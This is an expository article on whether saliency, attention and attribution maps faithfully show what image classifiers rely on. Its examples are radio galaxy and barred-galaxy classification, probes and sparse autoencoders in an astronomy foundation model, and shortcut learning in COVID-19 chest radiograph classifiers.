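This mismatch is weaker evidence against the network than it might seem. Each feature summarises a patch of the image, so a feature computed just outside a lobe can still carry information about the lobe. A high weight also doesn't mean a position contributes much to the answer. If a feature has the value 5 on a lobe and the weight there is 0.2, the lobe adds 1 to the sum. If the same feature is 0 in the empty sky, that position adds nothing even with a weight of 0.9, but the attention map shows the sky as far more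 important. The map is therefore hard to read as a record of what the network relies on, whether or not it matches the features experts use.

The match is better in the class averages. The average attention map was a smooth central blob for FRI galaxies and more like a ring for FRII galaxies. Bowles and colleagues say this fits how people classify the galaxies, judging FRI sources by the brightness of the central engine and FRII sources by their lobes. But the Fanaroff-Riley rule excludes the central feature. A bright centre may influence astronomers working by eye, especially in images too blurred to separate the nucleus from the inner jets, but the team did not test this.

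The images contain much the same pattern. When Bowles and colleagues subtracted the average FRII image from the average FRI image, FRI sources dominated the centre, with rings further out, two of which they attribute to the lobes and hot spots of FRII sources. They caution against reading too much into this difference, since individual sources are much less distinct. Still, a map that only copied each image's brightness would also tend to have a brighter centre for FRI galaxies and more weight further out for FRII galaxies.

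Averaging also hides whether the maps highlight the lobes at all. The team rotated the test images at random before averaging, which smears any pair of opposite spots into a ring. A network that highlighted empty sky off to one side, at the same distance from the centre as the lobes, would have the same ring in its average map as a network that highlighted the lobes.

The strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation is that the pattern develops during training. At the earliest stage shown, labelled epoch 0, the average maps for the two classes were very similar, and the blob and ring appeared only later. The average maps also differed between correctly and incorrectly classified galaxies, and this difference partly followed the predicted class. So the network's design alone doesn't produce the pattern. But a network could learn to follow brightness for almost any task, because the bright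 pixels are where the galaxies are. To test this, researchers could train the same design on the same images with unrelated labels, such as whether a second source is visible, and see whether the blob and ring appear again.

### Choosing a model because its maps look right

There is a reasonable case for giving up some accuracy to get clearer maps. The difference between 84% and 87% is about five of the 153 test galaxies, and it could easily change with a different test set. The gap is small, but it probably isn't just luck, because it was similar on average across all four aggregation methods (82% for range normalisation and 86% for softmax). Bowles and colleagues argue that users can work more effectively with a network whose maps they can read.

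The team classified each test galaxy 1,000 times with random rotations, small shifts and changes of scale, and found eight that the network got wrong more than 95% of the time. For one of these, the map suggested that the network might have classified a single lobe as if it were a whole galaxy. In another, the bright source was off-centre, so the team proposed training on images with the galaxy in many more positions. Ideas like these are useful even if the maps match no expert criterion, because researchers can test them by retraining the network.

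Selecting the clearest maps weakens any later claim that the maps match what experts do. If the team preferred this network partly because its maps looked like an astronomer's, the resemblance is a result of their choice. Suppose each of the 16 combinations had a 10% chance of producing expert-like maps by coincidence. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The real combinations share a design and training data, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still well above 10%.

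Range normalisation also makes maps look clear whatever the network has learned. Suppose the values across an image range only from 2.00 to 2.01 before normalisation. Range normalisation stretches them to run from 0 to 1, while the sigmoid turns them into weights between 0.881 and 0.882, which would look like a flat grey map. The stretched weights affect the network's answer, because the network multiplies its features by them. But the strong contrast comes from the formula, so it isn't a sign that the network has found something meaningful.

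The sigmoid and softmax versions were at least as accurate as the range version, but their attention maps did not resemble the regions an astronomer would examine. A version with no attention gates reached 86% accuracy. Either these networks rely on the same features as the range version and their maps fail to show it, which would make attention maps unreliable, or networks can classify these galaxies well without relying on the regions an astronomer would examine. In that case, good accuracy is no reason to expect that a network uses the expert criterion.

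In an attention-gated network, normalisation is part of the classifier, so changing the normalisation changes the classifier as well as the map. In principle, a team could use faithful maps to find a version of the classifier that does rely on the expert criterion. By contrast, choosing a different attribution method for a trained network changes only the map.

### Ten methods on radio galaxies

*A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (2025) makes this second kind of choice. It compares ten attribution methods for classifying radio galaxies and judges their maps of FRI and FRII images by eye. The paper recommends Grad-CAM and two variants that weight the network's feature grids differently, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, because they highlight the galaxies' brightest regions, which correspond to known astrophysical features. The other methods tended to mark irrelevant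 or noisy areas. The paper leaves numerical measures to future work.

If a classifier relied on noise, a faithful map would highlight noise. Anyone who rejects a method because its maps look irrelevant is assuming that the classifier uses the features astronomers consider relevant, which the maps were supposed to establish. The watermark in the horse photographs would have looked just as irrelevant, even though the classifier relied on it.

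A map that highlights the brightest regions is also weak evidence that a network uses the Fanaroff-Riley rule. Porter and Scaife describe the rule as mainly concerned with where the brightest regions are, so a network that followed it would need to use those regions. A network that measured the size of the source, counted its bright spots or compared the brightness of its two sides would need to use them too. After noise removal, most of the sky has the value zero, and nearly everything that varies from one galaxy to another is in or around the bright sources, so a faithful map of almost any successful classifier would highlight them.

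Some methods, such as integrated gradients with a black baseline, can highlight only the sources that survived noise removal on these images. They therefore can't give any score to the empty sky just beyond a lobe, although a network might use that sky to judge where the source ends.

A network that followed the rule would need to use the source's outer edges as well as its peaks. In the 100-pixel example, removing the faint 20 pixels at each end changes the class from FRI to FRII without touching the two brightest regions. A map that highlighted only those regions would leave out the source's total length, one of the two quantities in the ratio. Such a map might look convincing to an astronomer, but if it were faithful, it would be evidence that the network does not follow the rule.

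Visual checks of this kind are still common. *RGC* (2025), which introduces a classifier for radio galaxies, draws Grad-CAM contours over eight sources from each of four classes, for six models, and calls them "a clear visual diagnostic" of how well each model's focus matches the structure of the source. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to judge whether a network attends to structures such as spiral arms and bars instead of the background or artefacts, but only as a supplement to numerical tests. These maps can reveal that a network ignores the galaxy, but a map that covers the galaxy is compatible with many decision rules.

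### A baseline inside the source

The earlier galaxy example can show how much of an agreement score comes merely from finding the source. In that 100-by-100-pixel image, the heatmap had an IoU of 0.33 with the astronomer's 1,000-pixel region.

Suppose that the source fills 2,000 pixels and contains the whole region the astronomer marked. If a map's top 1,000 pixels fall at random inside the source, about half of them will land in the marked region:

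IoU ≈ 500 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 500) ≈ 0.33

The heatmap's score is therefore no better than that of a map that finds the source and knows nothing about the region inside it.

If the source fills s pixels, the expert marks e of them, and researchers keep m of the map's pixels, the overlap expected by chance is me/s pixels. The table gives the baselines when e and m are both 1,000.

| Pixels available to the random map | Average overlap | Approximate IoU | Hit rate |
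|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (whole image) | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,250 | 800 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Other scores rise in the same way. A map spread evenly over the 2,000-pixel source puts half of its attribution inside the marked region, which covers only a tenth of the image. Its enrichment is therefore 5, even though attribution is no denser in the marked region than in the rest of the source.

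These averages are for scattered pixels, but real heatmaps form blobs. To estimate how much the score varies by chance, researchers can move a blob of the same size and shape to many positions inside the source and record the score at each. The pixels to use are easy to find in MiraBest because its images have had noise removed, and most pixels left above zero belong to a radio source. However, Bowles and colleagues estimate an average of about 1.4 sources per image, so researchers would first have to exclude the neighbouring sources.

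### Controls for coincidence

A random map inside the source is still a lenient baseline, because it ignores differences in brightness within the source. A stricter baseline uses the image itself as the map. Researchers can blur the image to the heatmap's resolution, keep the same number of pixels, and compute the same agreement score. If the heatmap scores no higher than the blurred image, the overlap is not evidence that the network uses anything more specific than brightness.

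For FRII galaxies, this control may be impossible to beat. If astronomers mark the hot spots, and these are the brightest parts of the image, the image itself will match their outlines almost perfectly. More precise outlines wouldn't help. Researchers would need galaxies whose brightest regions aren't the ones the rule uses, such as an FRII whose nucleus outshines its hot spots. A map that followed brightness would peak on the nucleus, but an astronomer would exclude the nucleus and mark the hot spots.

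MiraBest also contains images in which an unrelated background source is brighter than the galaxy in the centre. Porter and Scaife kept these because future surveys will include similar images. An astronomer would ignore the background source, but a brightness map would highlight it. Bowles and colleagues' map for their main FRI example also highlighted the surroundings of a second source, as did their map for an FRII that the network repeatedly misclassified as an FRI. These maps suggest that the network may respond to any source in the frame, though two images are too few to establish this.

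A centre-weighted map tests for another coincidence, since MiraBest places each galaxy in the middle. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a smooth blob that is the same for every image. In an image M pixels wide, the value at row i and column j is:

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−[(i − c)² + (j − c)²] / 2σ²), where c = (M − 1)/2

The paper sets σ, which controls the blob's width, to a quarter of the image's width. Bowles and colleagues describe their average FRI map as a centred Gaussian, which is the shape this formula produces. To be more than coincidence, that map would need to match an expert's idea of an FRI galaxy more closely than a fixed blob does, because the blob requires neither a network nor an image.

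Maps for the wrong class can show whether the overlap has anything to do with the classification. For an FRII galaxy, researchers can compute one Grad-CAM map for the FRII score and another for the FRI score. If both overlap equally well with the hot spots, the maps are probably locating the source instead of showing evidence for its class. However, if a two-class network's FRI score is the negative of its FRII score, the two gradients differ only in sign, so maps that ignore sign will always match. This control doesn't work for the attention gates in Bowles and colleagues' network, because they produce a single map for each image, regardless of class.

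Researchers should also score maps from untrained networks of the same design against the experts' regions. The randomisation tests described earlier check whether a map changes when the weights do, while this test checks whether its agreement score falls. A map could change a great deal and still highlight the source, in which case training would explain little of its agreement with the experts. Several untrained networks are better than one, because a single set of random weights might produce an unusually good or bad match.

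Finally, researchers can choose the network, the attribution method and the threshold before seeing any maps. If they need maps to choose, they can use one set of galaxies for that and compute the agreement score on another, reporting the scores of every combination they tried. The second set guards against picking a method that looked good on the first by chance. But a method that follows brightness will follow it just as closely in new images, so the researchers would still have to compare the new scores with those of the blurred images.

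## The right region but not the right property

A heatmap can show which part of an image a classifier relies on, but experts usually also look for a particular property in that region. They identify a barred galaxy, for example, by the long, straight shape of its bar. A heatmap that highlights the bar doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the bar's shape or on its colour or brightness.

In *The Hubble Sequence at z∼0 in the IllustrisTNG simulation with deep learning*, Huertas-Company, Rodriguez-Gomez and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to sort galaxies into four types, from ellipticals to late spirals, and computed maps with integrated gradients. They note that the maps help to locate the information the network uses but don't translate directly into physical features.

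The team still drew one conclusion about a property. Late spirals tend to be fainter than ellipticals, so the network might have recognised them by their lower signal-to-noise ratio. The team rejected this because the maps mostly traced the galaxies and not the noise around them. But noise also affects the galaxy's own pixels and makes a faint galaxy look grainier. The maps would have shown little in the sky anyway, because the team had subtracted the background and integrated gradients gives almost no score to pixels close to the baseline. A better test would be to add noise to images of bright ellipticals and see whether the network starts to call them late spirals.

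### Reading bar lengths off a heatmap

A heatmap's geometry might reveal a property such as length. *Explaining deep learning of galaxy morphology with saliency mapping* (Bhambra, Joachimi and Lahav, 2021) measured the lengths of galactic bars on heatmaps and compared them with human measurements.

They trained three convolutional networks on 61,578 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer questions about the shapes of galaxies. The networks learned to predict how the volunteers' votes would divide among 37 answers, one of which was that the galaxy has a bar. Nobody gave them any bar lengths. The team then used SmoothGrad, the noise-averaged gradient, to map the pixels that most affected the "barred" output, and measured each map in three steps:

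1. Keep only the pixels that score above a threshold.
2. Raise the threshold in small steps until the remaining pixels lie close to a straight line, or until fewer than a set number remain.
3. Take the greatest distance between any two remaining pixels as the length of the bar.

To judge straightness, the algorithm computes the correlation between the pixels' horizontal and vertical positions and stops when it exceeds 0.85. As printed, it requires a positive correlation, so a straight bar along one of the diagonals fails because its correlation is negative. A horizontal or vertical bar also fails, because its correlation is near zero however straight it is. A uniform bar five times as long as it is wide would pass only at tilts between about 21° and 69° in one direction, just over a quarter of all orientations. At other orientations, the algorithm would raise the threshold until fewer than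 40 pixels remained and take the span of those pixels as the "length". The printed algorithm also seems to contain a misprint, so the team's actual code may differ.

The human measurements come from *Galaxy Zoo* (Hoyle, Masters and colleagues, 2011), for which volunteers drew the bars of 3,150 galaxies on a website. Each galaxy has at least three drawings, although two of the 249 volunteers cast half the votes. Volunteers reproduced one another's lengths to 12 ± 17%, and Bhambra and colleagues took 17% as the human error. An astronomer who measured bars for *Galaxy Zoo* (2021), a later paper on how bars affect star formation, got lengths that averaged 87.8% of the volunteers'. People therefore differ over where a bar ends, but a constant difference like this wouldn't lower a correlation.

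Bhambra and colleagues used 1,050 of the galaxies to choose the settings and the other 2,100 for the test. They averaged the lengths from the three networks' maps, and these averages had a correlation of 0.76 with the volunteers' lengths. For comparison, they trained another network to predict bar lengths directly from the images, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.59.

This comparison doesn't show that heatmaps measure bars better. The direct network had only 2,520 images for training and validation, about a twenty-fourth as many as the others, and was tested on a different set of about 630 galaxies. Bhambra and colleagues attribute the network's poor result to the shortage of data. They chose not to equalise the training sets because they see heatmaps' ability to work without specialised measurements as a real advantage. That is a fair argument for using heatmaps, but we still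 don't know how the two methods would compare with equal data.

Human error explains little of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect correlation. In the largest group of galaxies that Hoyle and colleagues give figures for, the median bar length is 7.44 and the standard deviation is 4.19. A 17% error on a typical bar is about 1.3 in the same units, so perfect measurements would still correlate with the volunteers' lengths at about 0.95.

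### What the correlation owes to the galaxy's size

A more serious problem is that both sets of lengths include the galaxy's size as a factor. Galaxy Zoo scales its images so that large and small galaxies fill a similar part of the frame, so a length in pixels is relative to the galaxy's size. Bhambra and colleagues multiplied this length by the galaxy's measured radius to obtain a physical length. The catalogue lengths they used were also relative to the galaxy's size, and they multiplied those by the same radius.

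Let R be the galaxy's radius, m the relative length from the map and v the relative length from the volunteers. The two physical lengths are then:

map length = R × m

volunteers' length = R × v

The multiplication only restores the length that the volunteers originally drew, but it adds information about size that the map didn't contain. Because both products are large for large galaxies, they can correlate strongly even if m and v are unrelated.

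Suppose that the standard deviation of R is 40% of its mean, that those of m and v are 25% of theirs, and that all three vary independently. The map then contains no information about which galaxies have relatively long bars, but the correlation between Rm and Rv is still 0.69. Replacing every m with the same number raises the correlation to 0.83, because it removes the noise added by the uninformative measurements. Bhambra and colleagues also point out that their lengths are close to the volunteers' on average, but setting every m to the average relative length could produce the same agreement.

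These percentages are invented, and the direct network's result hints that the real effect is smaller. The team trained this network, too, on relative lengths. If they converted its predictions to physical lengths in the same way, the shared radius also raised its correlation of 0.59. A network that learned little would tend to predict an average relative length for every galaxy, so radius alone may not produce a correlation much above 0.59 in this sample. However, a badly trained network can also add its own errors, so this isn't firm evidence that the maps contributed the rest.

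The direct test is to correlate m with v before multiplying by anything, but the paper doesn't report this correlation. Researchers could also compare physical lengths among galaxies of nearly the same radius, and report the score of a constant m as the null baseline. If the correlation stayed high at fixed radius, the maps would contain real information about bar length, but if it fell to nearly zero, the 0.76 would mostly reflect the tendency of large galaxies to have large bars.

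### A bar's length and the other properties of a bar

Even a high correlation at fixed radius would not settle whether the fourth premise is true. It would show that the highlighted region is as long as the bar, but not which property of the bar causes the network to output "barred".

A network could identify bars by their colour rather than by the shape that astronomers use to define them. Hoyle and colleagues found that all but the shortest bars are redder than the disc around them, and Bhambra and colleagues trained their networks on colour images. A network that detected a reddish patch crossing the centre would highlight the bar from end to end, so its maps would still give the right lengths.

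Some of the maps show two blobs, one towards each end of the bar, with a gap over the bulge in the middle. The bulge is usually the brightest part of a galaxy, so these maps don't merely follow brightness. Bhambra and colleagues suggest that the networks ignore the bulge because unbarred galaxies have bulges too. This is plausible, and it means that such a map would overlap poorly with an astronomer's outline of the whole bar, even though the map might be faithful to the network.

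The network might instead produce the two blobs by recognising the bends where the spiral arms begin. In more than half of the 771 galaxies on which Hoyle's volunteers agreed most closely, the arms start at the ends of the bar, so the network would highlight the same two places. The distance between them would still be the length of the bar, and measuring it couldn't reveal that the network was using the arms.

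One of the method's failures may be better evidence than its successes of which property the network uses. In a galaxy tilted away from the viewer, the map covered the whole elongated disc, and the algorithm measured all of it as a bar. Bhambra and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the entire galaxy for a bar. That could happen if the network responds to any long, bright shape, whereas an astronomer distinguishes a bar from the disc that contains it. But this is only one galaxy, and the gradient map may have spread over the disc for other reasons. Researchers could test the explanation by tilting simulated unbarred galaxies by different amounts and checking whether the "barred" output rises.

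### Concept vectors and probes

Some methods test whether a classifier relies on a named property instead of a region. They use the network's internal features, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts with two sets of images. One set shows the concept, such as galaxies with elongated centres, and the other is a random selection. Researchers record the network's features at one layer for both sets and fit a linear boundary between them. The concept vector v is the direction that crosses this boundary at right angles, towards the concept. If h stands for the features of a new image and f for the class output, the output's sensitivity to the concept is:

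S = ∇f(h) · v

A positive S means moving the features slightly in the direction of the concept raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Researchers repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept set because an arbitrary direction can also give a high score.

The method's result depends on the choice of examples. Suppose a layer has only two features, one for elongation and one for redness, and the "barred" output uses elongation alone. If the elongated galaxies in the concept set are also redder than average, the vector will point partly along each feature. An astronomer collecting galaxies with red centres might choose nearly the same images and get the same vector. The redness concept would then get a high score even though the "barred" output does not use redness. To avoid this, the concept set and the comparison set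 should differ in elongation but match in colour.

A probe is a simpler, small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from the network's features at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new images, the property is decodable at that layer.

A probe can decode a property that doesn't affect the output. In the two-feature example, a probe can read redness perfectly, but changing that feature leaves the "barred" output the same. The networks in the bar study, for example, had to predict the votes for all 37 answers from shared features, so they needed information about the bulge for some answers even if they didn't use it to recognise bars. A probe can also predict a property from another that correlates with it. If long bars are usually red, it can predict colour fairly well from elongation alone.

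To show that the network uses a property, researchers have to change the features that carry it and see how the output changes. The result can be very different from what they would expect from the probes.

### When the best-informed part makes no difference

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with interventions in AION-1, a large network trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. The task was to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates its distance. Although this task is numerical prediction rather than classification, the distinction between the information a network encodes and the information it uses still applies.

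The network's predictions accounted for 86.9% of the variation in redshift when it had only each galaxy's total brightness at several wavelengths, and 93.1% when it also had an image. The team wanted to know what the image contributed. One candidate was spatial extent, meaning how far the galaxy's light spreads.

They tested this by replacing each image with either a compact spot or a wide blur of the same brightness as the original. The share of variation explained fell to 55.6% with the spot and 76.6% with the blur, both worse than with no image. The replacements also erased other details, such as spiral arms, but the spot harmed predictions most for extended galaxies and the blur harmed them most for compact ones. These opposite patterns are good evidence that the network relies on extent, because they should not have appeared if the only problem were that the images looked strange or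 lacked detail.

The team then looked for the part of the network responsible. AION-1 is a transformer, so its layers contain attention heads, which combine information from different positions. Of the twelve heads in the first block, Head 1 encoded extent best. A probe on its output explained 76.7% of the variation in extent, compared with 64.3% for the next best head. Head 1 also gathered information from the bright parts of the galaxy, as would be expected if it measured extent.

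Switching off Head 1 barely affected the redshift predictions. The share of variation explained changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for both compact and extended galaxies. A probe on the other eleven heads recovered extent as well as a probe on Head 1 alone. The network does use extent, but it stores the information in many places, so removing one has little effect. A researcher who used only the probe on Head 1 would have credited the wrong component, and one who only switched off Head 1 might have concluded that extent doesn't matter.

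Dust gave the opposite result. A linear probe on Head 3 explained only 26.4% of the variation in how much a galaxy's dust dims its light. Yet with Head 3 switched off, the share of redshift variation that the network explained fell by 5.2 percentage points overall and by 10.8 points for the dustiest fifth of galaxies. Switching off any other head in the block lowered the overall share by no more than 0.3 points. The team tested several operations that an astronomer might expect, such as correcting colours for dust in the Milky Way, and none explained what Head 3 does. The network may have found a method that astronomers don't use, or the tests may have missed a familiar one.

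### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only properties that researchers think to name. Examining individual units in the network doesn't easily solve this limitation, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes this problem for a weather-forecasting network and uses a sparse autoencoder to look for meaningful combinations of units.

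A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's features as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the original features from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual quantity to minimise, averaged over many inputs:

‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖E(h)‖₁

Here E(h) is the longer list and D(E(h)) is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in the list. Ideally, each entry will respond to one recognisable thing, such as a bar or a dust lane.

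In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) tried this on images from the Euclid space telescope. They analysed Zoobot, a network trained on Galaxy Zoo votes, and a second network trained to fill in hidden parts of galaxy images. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they found the strongest rank correlation with any Galaxy Zoo answer.

For Zoobot, the average over the autoencoder's 64 most frequently active entries was 0.296. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most, scored 0.176, and random features scored 0.041. When only the first five from each method were compared, principal components scored higher than the autoencoder, 0.618 to 0.402. The autoencoder also found things that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, including dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions.

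These scores are uncertain evidence of expert knowledge. The image-filling network scored higher than Zoobot, at 0.523, although it wasn't trained on any votes. Wu and Walmsley suspect this is because its features respond to image defects such as saturated stars, for which Galaxy Zoo also has labels. A correlation with the "barred" vote also wouldn't show whether a feature responds to shape or colour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. Elongation and redness don't always occur together in bars, but the more often they do, the harder they are to separate.

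Wu and Walmsley also didn't test whether the networks use the features they found, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, ran such a test on AION-1. This network can take as input a map marking where a survey's software detected a source. Moving the mark away from the galaxy made the network greatly underestimate the galaxy's brightness, even though the image hadn't changed.

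Kendiukhov then tried to restore the estimate by changing the internal features. In the simplest method, he subtracted the average features with a misplaced mark from the average with a correct one and added the difference to the features. This recovered 64.3% of the lost brightness, while a random change of the same size recovered 13.4%. He also trained 15 sparse autoencoders and used the entries that responded most selectively to a correct mark. This recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, and 13 of the 15 autoencoders did worse than the simple subtraction.

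Entries that looked like the right feature had some influence, but their appearance was a poor guide to how much. Retraining an autoencoder with the same settings but a different random start changed the recovery by as much as 18 percentage points. The autoencoders that reconstructed the features most accurately weren't reliably the best at restoring the estimate. The experiment covers only one effect at one layer of one network, so sparse autoencoders may do better elsewhere. But it suggests that anyone who finds a "bar" entry in a galaxy classifier should train several autoencoders and check that changing the entry changes the classifier's answer.

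### Changing the galaxy itself

Researchers can edit the image instead of interpreting internal features. A counterfactual image is the original changed just enough to make the classifier give a different answer.

*Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (Cao, Krieger and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that can produce counterfactual images. It compresses a galaxy image into a code with two parts, one for information about the class and one for everything else. A reversible network turns the first part into a point in a space where each class forms a cluster, and the classifier picks the class whose cluster is nearest. To make a counterfactual, the program moves the point into another cluster, runs the reversible network backwards to get a new code, and turns that code into an image.

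The team trained the classifier on 17,736 images in ten classes, and it was right about 80% of the time. Many of the program's edits made sense to an astronomer. Round galaxies became longer when the target was the cigar-shaped class, and edge-on galaxies gained or lost a central bulge. When the program changed a barred spiral into an unbarred one, the long central structure became rounder and the background stayed the same. A heatmap would have highlighted the centre whether the change was from barred to unbarred or the reverse, whereas the edited image shows how the centre changes when the class does.

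The edits between different kinds of spiral were barely visible. Cao and colleagues explain that compression removes fine structure such as spiral arms, so the program can't draw it. But they also report accuracies of about 70% to 90% for every class except disturbed galaxies, including tightly and loosely wound spirals. If the code contains so little about the arms, the classifier may be separating these two kinds of spiral by something else, such as the overall spread of light, though the images don't show what it is.

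These counterfactuals also explain only the classifier that makes them. Another network could classify the same galaxies differently, although researchers could test this by running it on the edited images. The method doesn't change one property at a time, either. When a bar becomes round, its brightness and colour may also change, and any of these changes could have affected the classification.

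To test a particular criterion, it is better to design the edits by hand. Researchers would first need to know which pixels belong to the bar. *BRAHMa* (2026) describes a network that Walmsley and Spindler trained on 5,054 galaxies to outline bars and spiral arms, and reports that its bar lengths agree well with those measured by Hoyle's volunteers. With such outlines, or with simulated galaxies, researchers could make three versions of each barred galaxy. The table shows what should happen to the "barred" output if the classifier relies on only one property.

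| Edit | Relies on the bar's shape | Relies on its colour | Relies on where the arms begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the bar the colour of the disc | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Rearrange its light into a round bulge of the same colour and total brightness | Falls | Roughly unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fade the arms near the ends of the bar | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |

A real classifier might rely on several of these properties, and the size of each fall would then show how much that property matters. It might also need two together, such as a shape that is both long and red, so the researchers should try the edits in combination as well as separately.

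As with deletion tests, the editing itself can affect the output, so researchers should make a similar change elsewhere, such as recolouring a bar-sized patch of the disc. Kendiukhov took the same precaution with AION-1 by making a change of similar size to an input that shouldn't matter.

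## Artefacts that a comparison of regions can miss

A classifier can rely on an artefact even if its heatmaps fall on exactly the features that experts use. Comparing the heatmaps with experts' outlines may expose an artefact outside those outlines, such as the watermark in the horse photographs. But the comparison can easily miss artefacts that affect the whole image, such as noise level, sharpness, or traces left by compression or a particular scanner. Some of these artefacts even raise the agreement score.

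### Artefacts without a location

In the earlier example, a galaxy's bar fills 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels. Suppose the classifier relies on both the bar and the noise level, because most of the barred galaxies in the training set came from a telescope with less noise. The noise is much the same across the image, so a faithful map would add roughly the same small amount to every pixel's score. This doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the top 1,000 pixels, the IoU, the result of the pointing game and the rank correlation all stay the same.

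The share of attribution inside the galaxy's bar would change, but probably not enough to cause concern. If the bar covers 10% of the image, and 70% of the attribution goes to the bar while the other 30% is spread evenly over the whole image, the bar's share is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73. A uniform map would score only 0.10, so astronomers would probably take 0.73 as good agreement.

Sharpness can be a worse artefact, because it may increase the agreement between the map and the astronomers' outline. A blurred patch of empty sky looks much like a sharp one, so a classifier can detect sharpness only where the brightness changes, such as along the edges of the bar. If a classifier relied on sharpness, a faithful map would highlight those edges and match the outline because of the artefact.

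Sound recordings have the same problem. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a classifier that recognised Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of the Pitt corpus, a collection of recorded speech. The classifier probably relied on recording conditions. These affect the speech too, so a map that highlighted only spoken words would not rule out that the classifier was using them.

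People can also introduce an artefact by choosing which images to include. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) mentions a bias in a widely used collection of brain tumour scans, which other researchers attribute to how radiologists selected two-dimensional slices from each scan. If radiologists choose slices differently for different tumours, the choice carries information about the class, but nobody could outline that information as a region on a slice.

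### COVID-19 and the source of the radiograph

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

Their first dataset copied the design of the earlier work. It had 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from ChestX-ray14, which comes from a single American hospital. Another 408 came from a public collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from scientific publications and websites, and 312 of these showed patients with COVID-19. A program that used only the collection each image came from would have an AUC of 0.9996 on this dataset.

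In the second dataset, the collection an image came from still identified its class perfectly, even though all the images came from the Valencia region of Spain. The 96,270 negative radiographs came from one hospital, and the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals in a different period. DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. The table gives the average AUC over five training runs.

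| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Valencia collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%.

A drop like this can have other causes. Published radiographs are more likely to show visible signs of disease, while many of the Spanish labels came only from laboratory tests, so classifying the two datasets might have been different tasks. The team checked this by counting a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. The AUC on outside images was then 0.74 instead of 0.70, a difference within the variation between runs, and most of the gap remained. Simpler models did not generalise better either.

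The team then computed maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case radiographs without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where radiologists would look. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the left or right side of the body. Others highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one positive radiograph, the highest scores were in the bottom corners.

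These artefacts have a location, so a score for overlap with the lungs could have exposed them. But a low score could also have meant that the maps were wrong. To test the maps, DeGrave and colleagues replaced the top-scoring 10% of pixels in 100 radiographs with pixels from an average positive image. This affected the output significantly more than replacing random pixels did.

### Generated and hand-made changes

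To find differences that the maps might miss, the team trained two networks to convert radiographs from one class to the other. Network G turns a negative radiograph x into one that looks positive, and network F turns a positive radiograph y into one that looks negative. Two further networks try to tell the converted images from real ones, and G and F learn to fool them. Training also penalises this quantity, averaged over many images:

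‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The first term is small only if converting a negative radiograph to positive and back returns the original. This makes G less likely to produce a radiograph of a different patient.

The converted images contained both medical signs and artefacts. G made both lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 can, and F made them clearer. But the networks also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to their new class.

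DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the conversion had altered most of the features the classifiers used. Together, the changes were enough to reverse the classifiers' answers. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, because a classifier that relied on the lungs alone would also have changed its answer. The conversion networks learned from the radiographs and not from the classifiers, so they show which differences the classifiers could have used.

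To measure reliance, the team edited individual features by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and recorded the output as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of COVID-19. The negative radiograph's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive radiograph's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network was also using something other than the markers.

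As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the classifier's output for the positive radiograph as much as the marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised its output for the negative radiograph more than the marker did. This control is fairly weak because few random patches contain a bright letter with sharp edges. Swapping markers between two negative radiographs would have shown whether the marker's style mattered or whether any pasted letter had the same effect.

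The shoulders tended to reach the top of the image in positive radiographs and to lie slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, the classifier's output rose from −11.24 to −4.77. The predicted chance of disease became several hundred times higher, though it was still below 1%. Reliance on position is hard to detect with a region score, because the classifier can use where a structure is without using its appearance.

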